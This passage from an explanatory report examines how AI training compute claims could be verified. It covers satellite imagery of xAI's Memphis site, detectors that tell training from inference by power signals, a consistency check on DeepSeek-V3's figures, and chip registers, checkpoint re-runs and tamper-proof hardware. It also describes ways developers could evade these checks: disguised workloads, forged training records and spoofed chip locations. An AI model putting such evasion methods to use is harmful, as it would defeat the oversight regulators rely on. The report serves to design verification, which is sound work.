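The study's other case, xAI's first Colossus site, is in a formerly vacant Electrolux factory in Memphis. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*, xAI says it built the first system in about 122 days and doubled it in another 92, reaching around 200,000 chips. Reusing a factory removes much of what observers normally watch, such as land clearing and construction of the main hall. But xAI still had to put cooling equipment, substations and gas turbines outside.

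The turbines led to a public dispute in 2025. According to the study, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. A photograph taken from an aircraft on 31 March 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaigning legal group, showed many more, and the study puts the number at 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove some. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

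The campaigners had a stake in the result, but this hardly matters for the turbine count, since anyone can recount from the photograph. Checking the accusation that xAI broke its permit also requires documents showing what the permit allowed. An ordinary photograph cannot show how many turbines were running. Thermal images are better evidence of that, since a working turbine gives off hot exhaust, but they show only which turbines were hot when the aircraft passed.

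The study concludes from the October image that xAI was keeping to its limit. That is reasonable for this site on that day, but it does not cover turbines elsewhere. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggested it may have done this to get approval faster.

The photographs contradicted a claim about power generation, but nobody could have used them to check a claim about compute. The number of turbines was falling while the city's electricity utility, which supplied the site with 150 MW in May 2025, expected to add another 150 MW that autumn. Someone who used the number of turbines to estimate computing activity could have concluded that the site was winding down just as it was getting more power.

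The study also tried to estimate the new grid supply from an image. One substation looked about as large as another that the utility had labelled 150 MW on a map, so the study inferred the same capacity, which matched the utility's announcement. This estimate relied on the utility's own figure for the other substation. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ran from about 200 to 500 MW, which the study calls consistent with the published 300 MW, but that range would also have been consistent with a claim of 220 or 480 MW.

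### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the study's summary of their argument, the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from the images.

According to the study, images still provide an independent check on construction and visible equipment, and allow a broad estimate of capacity. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may also show how racks will be laid out, which could help in estimating the number of chips, though the study notes that satellites can't see the chips themselves.

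The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The Horinger case supports Heim and Pilz on chips, since the chip type came from sales estimates and the occupancy from a report. They are also right about power consumption, because cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, not how much it uses. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity. Their objection looks too strong on power capacity, since Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That might be accurate enough for a treaty limiting the size of data centres, but an inspector checking a limit on training compute would mostly want the missing information about chips and power consumption.

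### What a lasting monitor would need

A public body could do some of this work better than a nonprofit that has to raise money each year, but it would first need a steady budget. According to the study, a recent high-resolution image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, images of Epoch AI's 99 sites would cost about $1.2 million a year if taken monthly and about $5.1 million if taken weekly, excluding analysis. The weekly total is tiny compared with the cost of the data centres, but it exceeds the $3 million that Epoch AI was trying to raise to expand its work.

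The body would also need to start collecting thermal images before anyone was under suspicion, because it could not count on buying them later. A second team should make its own estimates from the same images without seeing the first team's. Someone should also be responsible for comparing the results with companies' claims every year, a job nobody had for CFC-11.

Proposals so far tend to treat imagery as one tool among several. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would combine remote evidence with on-site inspections. The Federation of American Scientists study recommends that international organisations consider satellite images for verifying future AI agreements, but it does not name an organisation or suggest a budget. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a team analyses satellite images as part of the agency's checks on nuclear activities.

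States have to declare their nuclear sites and materials to the agency, so that team can check its images against the declarations. The European, Californian and New York laws do not require developers to declare the capacity of each data centre. Until some government requires this, a monitoring body would mostly be checking claims made in press releases.

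## From a data centre's capacity to one developer's training run

Even if a monitoring body knew exactly how much computing a site had done in a year, it could not tell whether a developer had truthfully reported one model's training compute, because it would first have to make three attributions.

1. The developer. Which company used the chips, and for how much of the year?
2. The type of work. Were the chips training models or answering users' questions?
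3. The run. Which of the training operations went into the model named in the report?

Google's site in Omaha, for example, performs roughly 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year if its chips use 16-bit numbers, half as many as with 8-bit numbers. If a developer had 40% of the site, used half of that for training and did five runs, the average run would use 10^26 FLOP, exactly the threshold in California and New York. If the developer had only 20% of the site, the average would be half the threshold, but the cooling towers would look the same.

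Investigators of CFC-11 could divide total emissions among possible sources because an inverse model reconstructed the wind's path to their stations. Weather services record the wind, and foam makers cannot change it. Nothing comparable links a chip to the developer using it. If the developer rents the chip, the link is a contract, which the parties can keep secret and change at short notice.

Cloud companies know who their tenants are because they bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that providers could use the data they already collect for billing to sort their customers' work into rough categories. A regulator with the power to demand those records could learn a good deal from them, but an outsider would not have access. If a developer owns its data centre, there is no separate provider with billing records to request.

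A developer can also divide one training run among several sites, in which case no single site's total reveals the size of the run.

### Training or serving users

A site's average power is little help with the second attribution. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain that these sites put on electricity networks, describes the power needs of training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) as comparable. But training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the power used for inference varies unpredictably. Some sites may do both at once. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a site where users' requests get priority on the chips and training jobs use whatever is left.

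Training is easier to recognise on a scale of seconds. The chips in a large run all work through a batch of data, then exchange their results before starting the next batch. The cycle takes about a second, and power use drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. In inference, requests join and leave the queue all the time, so the chips have no common rhythm.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to reliably tell apart training, inference and other work as an open question. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected this to be difficult using power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to prevent it. Three studies from 2026 have since tested the idea at different distances from the chip.

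Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, taught a program to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular pattern of training in the power supply of a whole facility.

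| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Readings from inside the chip, once a second | Probe on the chip's power cable | Meter on the facility's supply |
| Tested on | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, with up to eight chips at once | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | Simulated data only |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms |
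| Detection of the hardest disguises tested | 43% to 87% | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

The accuracy figures for the first two are high, but Rahman and Tajdari used readings collected by the operator's own software, which could replace them with invented ones. They acknowledge that their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

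With a separate probe, an observer doesn't have to trust the company's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp write in their abstract that an observer can read this signal without the operator's cooperation, but they write in their discussion that the probe requires physical access to the equipment and probably continuous monitoring on site. The company would therefore still have to cooperate by letting a technician attach the probe to its chips.

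A facility meter is less intrusive, and an inspector could seal it, but it has to take readings faster than an ordinary electricity meter. Kimpson and colleagues found that it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When they averaged over a full second, which is about the length of the training cycle, detection fell to roughly a third.

False alarms matter more when a meter runs all the time. At a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results of many periods, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites. The most successful disguise escaped the combined test in 13% of runs, but the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same training result. That figure comes from an experiment with a model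 of 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading one, and may not be the same at full scale.

The larger doubt concerns the simulation, which represents training with a published model of power use. Nobody has been able to test that model against measurements from a large facility, because operators keep those private. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real data. If inference is more regular than they assumed, honest sites will set off more alarms. Some inference probably is regular, such as running a large batch of test questions overnight. Equipment that smooths a site's demand to protect the electricity grid could also weaken the rhythm before it reaches the meter.

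Even a perfect detector might not classify compute the way the law does. Chips that generate artificial training examples are running a finished model, so the detector would classify the work as inference, but the European guidelines generally count it as training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the physical signs of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two activities become more alike.

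### From a rhythm to a number of operations

Detecting training does not show how large the run is. Total energy seems a better guide to that, because every operation uses some:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

But the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. For 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. If a meter showed that the chip had used 1,000 joules on arithmetic, the chip could have performed anywhere from 4.6 × 10^14 to 9.1 × 10^14 operations.

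They then asked how much undeclared work could fit within this uncertainty, even if the developer described its declared work truthfully. They measured this as a share of what the machine could do if it ran only the declared kind of arithmetic. The share can exceed 100% because the undeclared work may use a faster number format. In a test they hid 41%, and they calculated that no more than 116% could be hidden. With several further conditions, including a verifier who re-runs the declared work, the maximum fell to 5.9%. One of these conditions is knowing the chip's clock speed, and they know of no method ready for use that would let an outsider determine it reliably.

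Nobody has shown that the figure of 5.9% of peak capacity holds for a whole data centre. If it did, a site with Omaha's capacity could still perform about 3.7 × 10^26 undeclared 16-bit operations a year, enough for three training runs above the Californian threshold.

### A check on DeepSeek-V3

Where a developer publishes details of a run, outsiders can at least see whether its figures agree with each other. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did this for its V3 model in a technical report of December 2024. V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 37 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six operations per active parameter for each token gives

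6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported that this training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Each chip must therefore have averaged

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second,

or about 35% of the peak of 9.89 × 10^14. This is a plausible utilisation for a large run. If DeepSeek had reported 1 million chip-hours, the chips would have needed to run at 92% of their peak, which would be very hard to believe. If it had reported 10 million, they would have averaged only 9%, and a reader would wonder what else they had been doing.

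The check is rather loose, because anyone who accepts a utilisation between 15% and 60% would have accepted any figure from about 1.5 to 6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak speed is twice as high. Utilisation against that peak is 17%, which is low but not absurd.

A false report would easily pass this check if its figures were consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the chip-hours it reported, the calculated utilisation would still be 35%. The two figures may not be separate measurements, since the technical report gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate comes to exactly 2.664 million chip-hours. All the inputs come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model, but they cannot count the tokens or the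 chip-hours.

Still, the chip-hours would be the most useful figure to verify. If they are correct, the run could not have reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, because the chips would have had to exceed their peak speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would have had to average 53% of peak, which is high. A regulator who confirmed the chip-hours could therefore be almost certain that the run was below the threshold, without having to trust the number of tokens.

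### Evidence that depends on an agreement

Most proposals for checking compute reports begin by counting chips and the hours they ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives a verifier three tasks: to confirm that the declared uses of the chips are true, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large collections of chips elsewhere. It identifies six "layers" of evidence: security features on the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cover much of the same material. The field is small, and Baker and Kulp each co-wrote one of the three detection studies, so agreement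 among these papers is weaker evidence than it may appear.

Each of the main substitutes would supply something that the atmosphere or an outside observer supplied for CFC-11.

| Substitute | Missing condition it supplies | Cooperation it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | A definite claim about who holds which chips | Makers, sellers and owners report every transfer | Possible with existing technology, though remote location checks need more secure chips |
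| Inspections | An observer from outside the company | Repeated entry to the site | Possible at once |
| Metering | A physical trace recorded while the work is going on | Permission to install and protect the meters | Detection methods tested only on a few chips or in simulation |
| Training records, partly re-run | A link between the chips and a particular model | Access to code, data and saved copies of the model | Needs secure computers that both sides trust, and better tests for forged records |
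| Hardware that attests to its work | A record that the operator cannot alter | Makers build it in or owners fit it, and neither weakens it | Some components in use, complete systems at an early stage |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register could begin at the factory. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. In time, a chip's location might be checked by timing its replies to servers in known places, since the delay limits how far away it can be. But anyone who extracted the secret key used to sign those replies could make the chip appear to be anywhere.

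A register and a count establish how many chip-hours were available, and the developer then has to account for them. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and its owner can document 21 million. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 600,000 chip-hours could have produced about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is far below the European threshold, so the owner could not have hidden a run of that size at the site. But it is too close to the limit of 10^24 in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' draft treaty to establish whether a hidden run exceeded that limit.

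Larger sites need much better records. At Omaha, 1% of a year's chip-hours would be enough for a run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector would have to account for more than 99% of those chip-hours to rule out a single run at the European threshold.

This calculation also assumes that the documented 21 million hours are real. A verifier could test that if the developer saved copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code used in between. The verifier would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether it produced the next copy. If a run had 2,000 intervals and 5% of the records were false, re-running 60 intervals would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record and would use 3% of the original computing. If only 0.5% were false, the chance would be about 26%, so spot checks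 are much better at finding large deceptions than small ones.

These odds assume that a re-run always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because someone could design data and code to pass the test. Re-running also requires a computer that both sides trust, since the developer needs to know that its model won't be stolen and the verifier needs to know that the machine isn't rigged. The United States and China would each find it hard to accept a data centre run by the other.

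Hardware could automate some of this work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters that count clock cycles or some other measure of activity and sign the readings with a secret key. A verifier could then trust a reading without trusting the company that sent it. A related proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save the contents of the chip's memory so that a verifier could compare them with the declared work.

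In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the framework as being at an early design stage. Some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips. But a verifier would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, which may be the hardest part for an American chip in China or a Chinese chip in the United States.

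Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the least technical methods and the most ready to use. An engineer who worked on a run can name the developer, the type of work and the model in one conversation, which no meter can do. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and well precedented, but question how well they would work. A violation known only to a few loyal employees might never come out, and a government hiding a run could punish anyone who spoke about it.

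### What consent adds and what it costs

If these methods worked, they would give better evidence than air measurements did in the CFC-11 case. Scientists using an inverse model traced the new emissions only to a group of provinces, and published the result about six years after the emissions began to rise. A register combined with sampled records could identify a particular model within months of its training. It could also clear an honest developer, because a site that accounts for nearly all of its chip-hours has come close to proving that it did not carry out a large undeclared run. Low readings at Gosan would not have proved that no factory in China was making CFC-11, because the station could not detect emissions from much of the country. The chance to be cleared gives a company or country that wants to be believed a reason to cooperate.

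But scientists at Gosan did not ask China for permission to sample the air or need a list of factories. Their instruments would have recorded gas even from a plant that the Chinese government did not know about, whereas inspectors generally go where someone sends them. China belonged to the Montreal Protocol throughout, but its consent did not reveal the firms that were hiding production from their own government. A state that signed an AI agreement in good faith could likewise fail to declare a data centre because it did not know what was inside.

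Because these checks need the reporter's consent, the reporter can also weaken the evidence by delaying a visit, refusing to share code on grounds of commercial secrecy, or withdrawing from the agreement when the results become inconvenient. American companies could not have used any of these tactics to stop an aircraft from measuring methane over their fields.

Supporters can reply that a reporter would consent once, before it had anything to hide, and that everyone would notice if it later withdrew. Baker and colleagues observe that when a state refuses to cooperate with nuclear inspections, others can presume it has something to hide, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. This is a good answer for a declared site if the agreement specifies what inspectors may see and how soon. If the agreement promises only "reasonable access", others could infer little from a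 refusal.

It does not help with a site that nobody has declared. Of the six layers, only national intelligence seems likely to work without the other side's agreement, and other countries would have trouble checking its findings. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images below all six, as a supplement.

The best independent evidence about undeclared sites may come from chip manufacturers. If they had sold a million H100s and owners had declared 940,000, no developer could hide the missing 60,000 by editing its own report. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks, but they might also be broken, in a warehouse or waiting for a building to be finished. Investigators would have to estimate how many chips are normally unused for these reasons, much as CFC-11 investigators had to estimate how much of the gas was still in old foam.
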